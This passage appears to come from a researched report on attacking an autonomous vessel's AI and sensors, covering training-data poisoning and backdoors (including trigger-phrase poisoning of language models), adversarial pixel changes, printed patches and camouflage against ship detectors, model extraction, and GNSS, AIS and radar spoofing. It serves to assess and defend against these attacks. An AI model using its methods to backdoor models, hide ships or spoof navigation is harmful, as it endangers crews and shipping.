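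The number of false alarms depends on how much clean data there is. The proportion of poisoned pictures in the test set is not known, but if half were poisoned, the network would have flagged about 10% of the clean ones. At that rate, in a set of 10,000 pictures with the same 100 poisoned ones, it would still find 71 but would also flag about 960 clean pictures. Its precision would fall to about 7%, and someone would have to look through more than 1,000 pictures to find the 71.

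The network might still be worth using. Walter and colleagues suggest using it to select pictures for closer inspection, not as a complete filter. If the trigger is visible, such as a coloured flag, a developer who confirms one poisoned picture could search the rest for the same trigger and uncover the whole attack. The 29 missed pictures are more dangerous if the developer only deletes the pictures the network identifies, or if people cannot see the poison, as in a clean-label attack.

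Walter and colleagues also recommend storing a hash of the data, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a file. The hash would have exposed the tampering in the Bauza trial if the developers had recorded it beforehand and kept it out of the intruder's reach. It cannot help with pictures that were already poisoned when the developers collected them from the web.

### Whether 29 poisoned pictures could be enough

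Researchers have usually measured the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. By this measure, whether 29 poisoned pictures are enough depends on the size of the training set, because they make up 2.9% of a set of 1,000 but only about 0.03% of a set of 100,000. If an attack needed 1% of the data, 29 pictures would be enough for a set of up to 2,900. Experiments sometimes use much larger shares, such as the 50% poisoning rate that Dunnett and colleagues used for their own method.

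Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged the practice of measuring poison as a percentage of the training data. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using larger datasets for larger models. The poison taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One hundred were not enough. The result suggests that a larger dataset may not protect a model by diluting the poison. It also suggests that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned samples, and 29 is well below the 100 that failed. However, the minimum may be very different for a ship detector, which is trained on images rather than documents.

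In theory, one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves this for simple linear models and a common type of neural network. The result means that no minimum above one holds for every model, but it does not show that one doctored photograph would take over a detector trained on thousands of pictures of the sea.

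Attacks that keep the labels correct usually need more poisoned data, because a model can learn to classify each picture from its real content without relying on the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested two such attacks with a tenth of the target class poisoned. One succeeded 48% of the time and the other 2%, so the researchers poisoned half of the class in their main experiments.

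The amount of poisoned data an attack needs also varies with the dataset. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), poisoning 1% to 2% of a film review dataset made the attack succeed nearly every time. On a hate speech dataset, poisoning 0.5% had no effect, and even 10% raised the success rate to only about 60%.

It also matters which 29 pictures remain. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) improved clean-label attacks by choosing which pictures to poison instead of taking them at random, because some contribute much more to the backdoor than others. The Plymouth network probably finds conspicuous triggers most easily, though this is untested. If so, the pictures it misses would be those with faint or small marks, which may also be the least effective. But an attacker who knew about the network could design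 poison to escape it, and the missed pictures might then be the most effective.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the poison instead of weakening it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7", as well as correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network misread 9.8% of them as 7. The figure rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4. Without the patch, the network misread at most 0.3% of the new pictures as 7.

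In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appeared with the shape of a digit from 0 to 4, so either could have been the reason for the label "7". The extra clean pictures worked because they contained the same shapes with different labels, which left the patch as the explanation. When the team instead added the same number of clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate fell to 6.2%, so the quantity of data was not the cause.

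The effect appeared on digits that the attacker had never poisoned. On the poisoned digits, 0 to 4, the patch almost always worked, with or without the extra data. The equivalent at sea would be an attacker who marks only pictures of fishing boats and gets a trigger that also hides tankers. The developer's clean pictures of fishing boats would help cause this. The attacker would not need this effect to hide fishing boats, which are already in the poisoned pictures.

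Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the share, *S*, of the planted behaviour that a model acquires from *n* poisoned and *m* clean examples:

*S = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)).*

*q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, while *a* and *c* are constants that represent the tendency of training to keep the model as it was. In the researchers' illustration, with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *S* is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to about 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The result was similar in one of their language-model experiments with the same quantities, where the planted behaviour, answering in German, rose from 0% to 72% of responses to the trigger.

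With *n* = 29, the term *c/n* is about 52, and *S* cannot exceed 0.02 however much clean data the developer adds. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so this limit is not a forecast for ships. But their experiments also suggest that adding clean data can strengthen an attack only if the attack includes some minimum number of poisoned examples. Even with 100,000 clean examples, the model that answered in German needed about 500 poisoned ones.

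A developer who suspects a batch of pictures from an outside supplier might train a trial model on that batch alone, find nothing wrong and accept it. The same batch could still produce a backdoor when mixed with the developer's own clean pictures. Hospitals can face the same problem, since they also train models on data from many sources.

None of these experiments measured how many poisoned pictures it takes to plant a trigger in a ship detector, so they don't show whether 29 would be enough. The danger is greater if the attacker was able to change the labels, as the Plymouth team was. But the developer can test the detector directly rather than rely on figures from other models. The trigger is visible in the 71 poisoned pictures already found, so the developer can remove those pictures, retrain the detector and hold the same flag in front of the camera before the vessel leaves harbour.

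## Altered images and printed patches that fool ship detectors

An attacker can fool a detector even if it was trained only on clean images. This kind of attack, called evasion, changes the image instead of the model and exploits how a neural network combines thousands of pixels into one score. The attacker can spread a faint change over the whole image or confine a strong change to a patch. Both methods use similar mathematics, but only the patch is easy to put on a ship.

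### A small change to every pixel

The simplest way to calculate such a change is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It turns an original image *x* into an altered image *x′*:

*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).*

Here θ stands for the model's trained parameters, *y* for the correct label and *J* for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function reduces each of these numbers to +1 or −1, so every pixel changes by the same amount, ε. The method therefore brightens or darkens each pixel, whichever increases the loss.

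During training, a developer keeps the images fixed and uses gradients to adjust θ and reduce the loss. The attacker instead keeps θ fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image and increase the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces *y* with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. An attacker hiding a boat from the Bauza needs no particular label and would step in whatever direction lowers the confidence scores. These attacks are all open-box, because calculating the gradient requires θ.

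A toy detector shows why a faint change to an image can be enough to fool a detector. Suppose it takes 10,000 grey pixels as input, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each value by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, *z*. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts *z* into a confidence score. To reduce the confidence from 0.82 to 0.30, an attacker has to lower *z* from 1.52 to −0.85, a drop of about 2.36.

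The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε, so that each change pushes *z* down. If *n* is the number of pixels and *m* the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, the total falls by

*ε × m × n = ε × 0.01 × 10,000 = 100ε.*

A fall of 2.36 therefore requires ε of about 0.024. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, and 0.024 of that range is 6 steps. Few people would notice a change of that size, yet it lowers the confidence from 0.82 to 0.302, just above the Bauza's threshold. A seventh step lowers it to 0.23.

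Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the detector, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has the same size and each pixel moves up or down by 0.024 at random, *z* typically changes by about 0.024 instead of 2.36, which shifts the confidence by less than 0.004. A detector can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail against a deliberate pattern no stronger than the grain.

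Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method with ε at 0.25. A simple classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong. A change that large is visible, but they also changed a large network's answer on a photograph with a step equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store.

They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they add up evidence in a nearly linear way, much as the toy detector does. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, having found that networks are markedly non-linear even within a small change to the image, and more so in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So although the toy detector illustrates well how small changes add up, it is a poor guide to how large a change would fool a detector such as YOLOv8. This disagreement about the cause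 does not affect the measured error rates.

### Repeated steps and searches without gradients

In a linear model, the best direction is the same everywhere, so one step is enough. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, and an attacker does better by taking small steps and recalculating. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) describe this repeated form in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*:

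*xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y))).*

Each step has a small size, α, and starts from the image the previous step produced. The clip function then keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range, so the total change stays small however many steps the attacker takes.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 photographs. A single step halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε they tried, but larger values reduced it little further until the noise began to ruin the picture for people too. The repeated form produced finer patterns that fooled the classifier more often and left the picture recognisable. Walter and colleagues chose projected gradient descent, a widely used relative of this method, for the patch attacks in their 2025 study of a vessel with several sensors. They assumed the attacker had full access to the model.

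Evolutionary search uses only the detector's scores, so it does not need that access. The attacker starts with a set of random changes, keeps those that lower the detector's confidence most, and combines or slightly alters them to produce the next set. The drawback is that the attacker has to run the detector on every candidate.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) took this approach to an extreme by altering only one pixel, which could be given any colour. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, this changed the answer for about 68% of the pictures, but some images in that version of the dataset already had blur, rotation or bad pixels. On the original version, the rate was between 23% and 35%, depending on the network. On images of 227 by 227 pixels, it was 16%, and the network's average confidence in the wrong answer was only 23%.

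The size of the image explains much of this decline. One pixel is about a thousandth of each small image but only a fifty-thousandth of each larger one. In the toy detector, if all the weights have the same size, changing one pixel from black to white lowers *z* by 0.01 and leaves the confidence at about 0.82. Changing fifty pixels lowers the confidence to 0.73, and the attacker would need to change about 236 to reach 0.30. Real networks depend on some pixels much more than others, which is why changing a single pixel sometimes fools them.

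### The digital tests on the Bauza

Walter and colleagues tried the same two kinds of change on the Bauza's detector. They altered pixels across a picture of a boat until the detector's confidence fell from 0.82 to below the 0.3 threshold.

They then limited the change to one pixel, which was less effective than Su and colleagues had reported, and to 50 pixels, which they say had limited success. They suggest that the Bauza's relatively high-resolution cameras are the reason, which fits the arithmetic above. The different task may also have contributed, because hiding a boat means suppressing every box the detector might draw around it, whereas Su and colleagues only had to replace one label with another.

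The result at 0.82 is a single picture, so it shows that the Bauza's model has the weakness but not how often an attack would work. Walter and colleagues print the gradient formula under the picture, but their text describes an evolutionary search left at its default settings. If the text is right, the attack did not need the model's parameters, and an attacker who tuned the search could probably do better.

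Even so, they considered this attack less likely at sea than a backdoor or a patch. The altered pixels exist only in the image data, so an attacker would have to change the video between the camera and the model while the boat was under way. That requires access to the onboard computer, which would give the attacker simpler ways to steer the boat.

They also object that an evolutionary search would be far too slow, because the attacker would have about 17 milliseconds to calculate a change for each frame. The one-pixel search by Su and colleagues could run the model some 40,000 times for one image. At a millisecond per run, that would take 40 seconds, or 2,400 frames of the Bauza's video.

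This objection is weaker than the one about access. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation per image, though it also needs the model's parameters. Su and colleagues also mention earlier work on universal perturbations, which are single patterns that mislead a classifier when added to almost any image. An attacker could prepare such a pattern ashore and add it to every frame with hardly any computation. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may become practical once methods are faster or generalise better, but the attacker would still need access to the video feed.

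An attacker may be able to avoid tampering with the video feed by printing the altered picture. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the prints with a phone and ran a classifier on the results. Many of the images still fooled it, although the researchers had made no allowance for the printer or camera. The images also fooled a phone app whose model the researchers had not used to make them.

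*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) had less success with this approach. Printing destroyed the faint patterns that ordinary gradient methods produced, so the classifier recognised the pictures correctly. When the attack accounted for the effects of printing and photography, the patterns survived, in many cases well enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero. Both experiments used prints at close range. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the prints made by Kurakin and colleagues seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance or angle.

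A faint pattern that covers the whole picture is of little use to an attacker at sea, because the attacker cannot repaint the sky and water around the ship.

### How an attacker designs a patch

An attacker using a printed patch can change only a small area of the image, but can change it as much as the printer allows. If the pixels in the toy detector's image start at mid-grey, each can move by 0.5 in either direction. The attacker then needs to change about 473 pixels to lower the detector's confidence from 0.82 to 0.30, a square of roughly 22 by 22 pixels in a 100 by 100 image.

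Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Patch* that one printed pattern could fool image classifiers in scenes its designers had never seen. The patch made the classifiers ignore the other objects in the picture and report a class the attacker had chosen. They pointed out that anyone could share such a pattern online for others to print and use without knowing how to make one.

A pattern designed for one photograph would fail as soon as the boat moved. The attacker therefore looks for a patch that works on average over many views. Walter and colleagues give the standard formula, in which the attacker chooses the patch *P* to maximise

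*E over x, l and t of [log Pr(ŷ | A(P, x, l, t))].*

The function *A* rotates and resizes the patch according to *t*, then pastes it into a background image *x* at location *l*. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the model outputs *ŷ* for the resulting image. *E* is the average over the backgrounds, locations, angles and sizes that the attacker considers likely. The logarithm gives heavy weight to views where the patch fails badly.

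The formula makes sense if *ŷ* is the wrong label that the attacker wants. Walter and colleagues describe *ŷ* as the true label, but a patch that maximised the true label's probability would help the detector. To hide a ship, the attacker would instead minimise the average of the picture's largest confidence score, which the Bauza compares with its threshold.

Suppose one patch lowers the detector's confidence score for a ship to 0.05 when seen head-on but leaves it at 0.75 from a slight angle, while another lowers it to 0.25 in both views. The averages are 0.40 and 0.25, so the attacker prefers the second patch, which also keeps the score below the 0.3 threshold from both angles. But a low average does not guarantee a score below the threshold in every view. With another patch, the ship could score 0.1 in nine views and 0.6 in the tenth, and the Bauza would stop on the tenth.

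### Patches tested on pictures of ships

Walter and colleagues consider a patch one of the most likely evasion attacks on the Bauza. The attacker can design it without access to the boat's model and then only has to place it in the camera's view. Unlike the flag in the backdoor trial, the patch requires no tampering with the training data.

Their own test supports this only in part. The detector no longer found the vessel when the patch was on its wheelhouse, but the team had added the patch to the picture digitally and did not test it at sea. The picture was also the one taken in bad weather, where the detector's confidence was only 0.57 before the patch was added. In the toy detector, a patch of about 15 by 15 pixels would lower the confidence from 0.57 to 0.30, which takes less than half the push needed to lower it from 0.82 to 0.30.

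They also don't describe a comparison with a plain patch of the same size. A blank sheet could have had some of the same effect, because covering the wheelhouse hides a feature that a detector might use to recognise a boat.

In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial patches with patches of random noise on HRSC2016, a collection of 1,061 overhead images containing 2,976 ships. They trained three YOLOv5 detectors, called N, S and M from smallest to largest, and designed a patch for each with full access to the model. The adversarial patches succeeded against 58.0% of ships for N, 49.3% for S and 54.1% for M. The random-noise patches succeeded against only 7% to 11%, so most of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the ship.

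The design minimised a weighted sum of the detector's highest confidence score for any ship in the picture, a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The last penalty makes the pattern smoother.

Designers of patches often darken, brighten or blur the training pictures, or add artificial rain, so that the patch will work in varied conditions. Liu and colleagues argued that altering the whole picture causes the detector to make background mistakes unrelated to the patch, and that these mistakes disrupt the search for a better pattern. They therefore introduced localised augmentation, which alters the ships and leaves the sea and harbour unchanged.

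Localised augmentation raised the success rate for M from 42.0% without augmentation to 54.1%. It had little effect on the other two detectors, with a rise of 1.1 percentage points for S and a fall of 0.8 for N. Liu and colleagues suggest that the smallest model cannot extract enough detail for the refinement to matter. Their main result is that patches can hide ships in overhead pictures about half the time, and the evidence that localised augmentation helps is weaker.

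They tried each patch on the other two detectors as well:

| Patch designed on | Success against M | Success against S | Success against N |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 54.1% | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| S | 34.5% | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| N | 31.3% | 41.9% | 58.0% |

The 49.9% figure is doubtful because the paper's text gives the gain from localised augmentation in this case as 5.4 points, which would make the success rate 39.7%. With either figure, a patch designed on one model kept more than half of its effect on the others, but the models are three sizes of one design, trained on the same images.

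Overhead images also differ from those taken by a vessel's camera. A satellite or aircraft looks down on the whole deck, where a patch can lie flat and keep nearly the same shape from one image to the next. The Bauza's camera looks across the water from a small boat and captures the side or bow of another ship, which grows from a few pixels to most of the frame as the two vessels approach each other. Liu and colleagues did no physical tests. They say that ships are hard to hide because a patch is small compared with the hull and often doesn't cover the ship's key features.

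The hull patches in *When appearance and motion disagree* were tested on images closer to the Bauza's viewpoint, which show USVs as they would appear to a camera on shore. The tests were digital, but the patches had to be printable, and the search for them allowed for glare, spray, motion blur and rough seas.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the patches hid 18% of the craft from one YOLO model (6 of 33) and 23% from a larger one (8 of 35). When the attacker knew only the model's family and designed the patch on a YOLO detector of another size, the patches hid between 18% and 29%. Against a detector of a different type, the rate fell to between 5% and 8%. With so few pictures, the difference between 18% and 23% means little, but the drop against a different type of detector is clearer.

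These rates are at most about half those Liu and colleagues reported. Differences in viewpoint, detectors, training data and patch size may all contribute. In the shore-camera tests, a patch usually spanned about 35% of the shorter side of the box around the craft. The tests excluded craft less than 32 pixels across, so the patch on the smallest craft would have been around 11 pixels wide. A camera can't record much of a pattern at that size, which seriously limits an attacker who has to hide a ship while it is still far away.

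Severe glare and spray raised the share of craft hidden from the detector by up to 22 percentage points, not counting craft that the weather alone had hidden. Rough seas made little difference. The low score in the Plymouth picture fits this result, because when light and rain have already lowered a detector's confidence, a smaller further drop is enough to hide a craft.

Changing a craft's label turned out to be a very different task from hiding it. In 420 attempts, no patch caused a detector to report a USV as a harmless vessel such as a fishing boat. An earlier method had made detectors label cars as buses in more than 90% of trials, and it is unclear which of several differences between the studies explains the failure. The USV study also used only 261 pictures of USVs for training, validation and testing combined, so it does not prove that relabelling ships is impossible.

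The published success rates do not show whether a ship would stay hidden throughout an approach. A patch with a 50% success rate could work on half the ships all the time or on every ship half the time. In the second case, the Bauza would stop almost at once. Testing a real patch on video would show which is happening, but Walter and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and the shore-camera study all used still images.

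### From patches to camouflage

A ship's owner can paint an area much larger than a patch. Aurdal, Løkken and Klausen (2019) trained one neural network to distinguish military from civilian vessels, then used it to train a second network that generated patterns to cover parts of the ships. They found the patterns very effective at confusing the first network.

In a follow-up, *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Brattli and colleagues (2020) degraded the patterns in various ways and found that the more degraded a pattern was, the less often it fooled the classifier. Patterns designed with degradation in mind seemed to hold up better, although the researchers call these results initial. Paint at sea fades, gets dirty and is hidden by spray, so a pattern that works only in perfect condition would be of little use to a navy.

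In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues from the same group report that a pattern designed against several classifiers at once weakened a wider range of them. This is a more realistic aim than defeating one known network, because a navy cannot know which model an opponent uses. All three studies concern classifiers that identify the type of ship in a picture, whereas a detector also has to find the ship.

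Patches appeal to navies because large equipment is hard to conceal in other ways. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) notes that nets are impractical for aircraft and ships, and proposes laying patches on top of these vehicles to mislead detectors that analyse drone footage. It concludes that patches are a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage.

*The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) tested 24 patches meant to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in overhead images. Some patches fooled the vehicle detectors, but the patches were on average 24% easier to detect than the vehicles under them. An opponent who trains a detector to look for patches could therefore find the vehicles more easily than if they had no camouflage. A brightly patterned panel on a wheelhouse could have the same drawback, and people on nearby boats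 might notice it too.

Designers can respond by making the patterns look ordinary. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) starts with a set of military colours, scatters points over a surface and divides it into the areas closest to each point. This gives a pattern of angular splinters like those on existing camouflage. The search moves the points but keeps the colours fixed. The patterns made several modern detectors less likely to detect people. The study did not test ships, but a grey and blue version would attract less attention on a hull than a rainbow-coloured patch.

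A hostile crew may not need altered images or printed patches. *When appearance and motion disagree* notes that Houthi forces in the Red Sea have attacked with converted fishing boats and placed dummies on board to suggest a crew. This deceives both cameras and human lookouts and requires no knowledge of the detector. However, the disguise makes a boat look harmless without hiding it, so it would not keep the Bauza moving.

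### Rehearsing on a copy of the model

Most attackers would have to design a patch on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this often works because models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a change that lowers one model's score tends to lower the others' too. When they used a neural network to make altered images of digits and gave them to a much simpler classifier, the two models chose the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. A third, less linear model agreed with the network in only 54.3% of such cases.

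Walter and colleagues describe patches as fairly transferable between models and infer that an attacker may not need access to the original model. The shore-camera results support this if the attacker knows the detector's family, but much less if not. An attacker who knows that the Bauza uses YOLOv8 would already know the family.

In model extraction, the attacker gets a closer copy of the target by training a new model to reproduce its outputs. The attacker then calculates gradients on the copy, which turns a closed-box problem into an open-box one. Walter and colleagues think rehearsing attacks would be the most likely motive for copying the Bauza's model, which is too cheap to be worth stealing as a product.

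They rated the risk as minimal, largely because the Bauza is hard to query. To submit a picture, the attacker would have to break into the boat's electronics or stage a scene in front of its camera. If each staged approach took ten minutes, 1,000 of them would take almost seven days without a break and yield only 1,000 yes-or-no answers, which is very little data for copying a detector.

The rating depends on the link to shore staying private. Walter and colleagues warn that anyone who could intercept and decode the labels and scores the Bauza sends ashore could use them in an attack. An attacker in a small boat could then hold up one pattern after another and read the scores, which would reveal much more than watching whether the Bauza stops. Walter and colleagues suggest rounding or hiding the scores, although this would also give the operator less information. Someone who captured the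 Bauza could look for the model on its computer instead of querying it.

An attacker may be able to rehearse almost as well on a substitute model, so the low rating for extraction also does not mean that rehearsal would be hard. In the shore-camera study, patches designed on a YOLO model of a different size worked about as well as those designed on the target itself. Liu and colleagues found a larger difference for their M detector, where the success rate was 54.1% for its own patch and 31.3% to 34.5% for patches from the other two models.

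In both studies, however, the substitute and the target were trained on the same pictures. An outsider without the Bauza's training set could expect a worse match than these figures suggest. Walter and colleagues advise developers to encrypt the training pictures and keep them confidential, because an attacker who stole them could build a substitute almost as useful as the model itself.

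## False positions and false ships on satellite navigation, AIS and radar

An autonomous vessel can run aground or hit another ship even if its detector makes no mistakes on any image. The route planner also needs the vessel's position, the positions of other ships and a chart. Much of this information reaches the vessel by radio, and an attacker who falsifies it doesn't need to find a weakness in any model.

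When an attacker adds an error to the planner's input, the planner's response may be exactly right for the false situation it receives. An officer who had only the false position would make the same mistake. More training would not help the planner, because its input no longer contains the correct answer. Only a second source of information can reveal the error. An adversarial patch is different because it leaves the boat visible in the image, where a person would recognise it.

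Such an attack exploits the sensor rather than the model, but the AI system still steers the vessel wrongly, as it would after an evasion attack. The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) warns in its *Guidelines for Cyber Risk Management in Autonomous Shipping* (2026) that attackers could blind an autonomous ship's navigation system or feed it misinformation. In *Collision-avoidance capabilities reduction after a cyber-attack to the navigation sensors*, Longo, Martelli and colleagues criticise research on autonomous navigation for its "blind trust" in sensor data.

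### How a false position moves the ship

A GNSS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. For each satellite *i*, at a known position *sᵢ*,

*ρᵢ = ‖p − sᵢ‖ + c·b,*

where *ρᵢ* is the measured distance, *p* the receiver's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, which means that tiny changes in timing produce large errors in position.

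The position calculation is valid only if each signal comes from the satellite it identifies. Many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, which is easy to jam or spoof with freely available tools, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026).

Jamming leaves the planner without a position, and software can respond by stopping or switching to another method. Spoofing gives the planner a wrong position, which the autopilot then steers onto the planned track. If the ship's true position is *p* and the error is *e*, the reported position is *p + e*. The autopilot steers until *p + e = r*, where *r* is a point on the track, and this puts the ship at *r − e*. An error of 300 metres to the east therefore puts the ship 300 metres west of where it should be, while the chart display shows it on course. Any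 alarm that compares the ship's position with charted depths uses the same false position.

Software can easily reject sudden jumps in position, because a vessel with top speed *V* cannot move farther than *V·Δt* between two positions calculated *Δt* seconds apart. This check does not catch an error that grows slowly. Ocean News & Technology describes "carry-off attacks", which gradually pull a vessel off course without setting off an alarm. The Bauza's camera would not protect against an attack that led the boat onto a submerged rock, because the detector looks for objects above the water.

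### False ships on AIS

AIS dates from the 1990s, and its designers paid little attention to security. According to Kessler and Zorri's *AIS Spoofing*, the protocol does not check whether a reported position is plausible, record when a message was sent, verify who sent it or protect its content from changes. A spoofed vessel looks the same as a real one on an electronic chart.

Jamming AIS removes other ships from the planner's list of contacts, although radar may still show them. False contacts come either from someone who deliberately broadcasts them or from an honest ship whose own GNSS receiver is wrong. The planner uses each contact to calculate how close the two vessels will pass. If *r* is now the contact's position relative to the vessel and *v* its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time *t* and distance *d*:

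*t = −(r · v) / ‖v‖²,  d = ‖r + v·t‖.*

Suppose two ships are approaching each other head-on, so the true *d* is zero. A constant position error of 500 metres to one side leaves *v* unchanged but makes the calculated *d* 500 metres. A planner that requires a gap of 400 metres would keep its course and hit the other ship. The error could come from either ship's GNSS receiver, because AIS gives absolute positions and the planner subtracts one from the other. Radar measures the distance between the ships directly, so a GNSS error doesn't affect it in the same way.

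An invented ship can make a vessel turn to avoid something that isn't there. Kessler and Zorri recount that in June 2021, AIS showed the British warship HMS Defender and the Dutch HNLMS Evertsen sailing from Odessa towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Photographs proved that both were still in Odessa. They point out that a false track does not have to survive close study. A route planner has to decide within minutes, and analysts might not expose the track until days later.

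Attackers can also use AIS to create false buoys. Some real navigational marks exist only as AIS signals and appear on a ship's chart and radar displays. A camera can't confirm such a mark because there is nothing in the water. Kessler and Zorri include fake virtual marks among the ways criminals could misuse AIS.

### False echoes and false waypoints

Marine radar calculates distance as *c·t/2*, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between a pulse and its echo, and takes direction from where the antenna is pointing. A jammer hides echoes by raising the background noise. A spoofer sends a pulse that resembles an echo, and the pulse's delay determines how far away the false object appears. Adding a false ship leaves the real ones on the screen, so hiding a ship is usually a different and harder task.

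The radar also needs a heading to place its echoes on a chart. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) describes a physical test in which electromagnetic interference was directed at the heading sensor, not at the radar. The radar picture jittered and swung wildly, with distortion ranging from slight to extreme. Digital and analogue radars from different manufacturers gave similar results. A person would notice the spinning picture at once, but unless its software checked for this, a planner would receive contacts whose positions kept changing.

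An attacker who can reach the ship's network can alter the radar picture before it reaches the screen. In *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System*, Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022) did this in simulation and concluded that the attacks were "feasible, rather easy to carry out, and hard-to-detect". They also built a detector that found anomalies in the radar feed in the same simulation and required no changes to the ship's equipment.

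Most research on adversarial patterns for radar, including the digital test of a radar patch described earlier, concerns synthetic aperture radar, which aircraft and satellites use to build detailed images of the surface. A ship's navigation radar operates from near sea level and produces much coarser echoes, so a pattern that hides a hull from a satellite might have no effect on it.

An attacker can target the planner more directly with false waypoints, the points that a ship steers towards. Longo, Martelli and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial waypoint injection attacks on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, simulated an attacker who exploits the collision avoidance system to draw a ship towards a chosen point. Across many simulated head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, the attacker brought the ship within 133 metres of that point on average, which is less than the length of many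 cargo ships. In a narrow channel, that could cause a grounding. However, the simulations amount to a digital test and do not measure how waves, wind or a suspicious operator would affect the attack.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Interference with GNSS is by far the best-documented of these attacks, and the evidence comes from recorded incidents. The most detailed counts come from Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking software. Windward uses the term "GPS jamming" for both jamming and spoofing.

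| Quarter | Worldwide count | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | over 13,000 vessels | new hotspots in the Persian Gulf, Mediterranean and Baltic |
| Q3 2025 | over 11,600 vessels | new hotspot near Nakhodka, on Russia's Pacific coast |
| Q4 2025 | about 6,700 vessels | 57% of events in the Gulf region, nearly 20% in the Black Sea |
| Q1 2026 | about 978,000 events | 98% in the Gulf region |

The last row counts events instead of vessels, so it cannot continue the trend. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* gives two figures, more than 1,100 and more than 1,650, for the vessels affected in the Gulf during the first two weeks of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Texas laboratory put the number at about 1,000 in March. The very large event count therefore reflects repeated interference with a fairly small number of ships.

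An earlier conflict with Iran had similar effects. Between 13 and 24 June 2025, Windward recorded interference with over 3,000 vessels, and 97% of them appeared to jump onto land. Since the 2026 war began, false positions have also produced 3.35 million apparent ship-to-ship meetings that never happened, according to Windward's *Q2 2026 Top 9 Maritime Risks* (2026). Spoofing can give many receivers nearly the same false position, so ships miles apart appear to be touching.

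Official figures are much lower because they depend on crews to report. *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, the British office that relays security information to merchant ships, counted 618 reports of GNSS interference between January and late August, with only 24 in the final 30 days. By comparison, ships broadcast 26,358 anomalous AIS positions in a single week. In December 2025, UKMTO (2025) said it had received one direct report in about five weeks and blamed a lack of compliance by crews.

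Reports of interference in August were below their March peak, but this does not show that the interference weakened. AIS-detected traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was about 90% below its pre-war level, so far fewer ships were there to report it. UKMTO considers physical attacks the greater concern.

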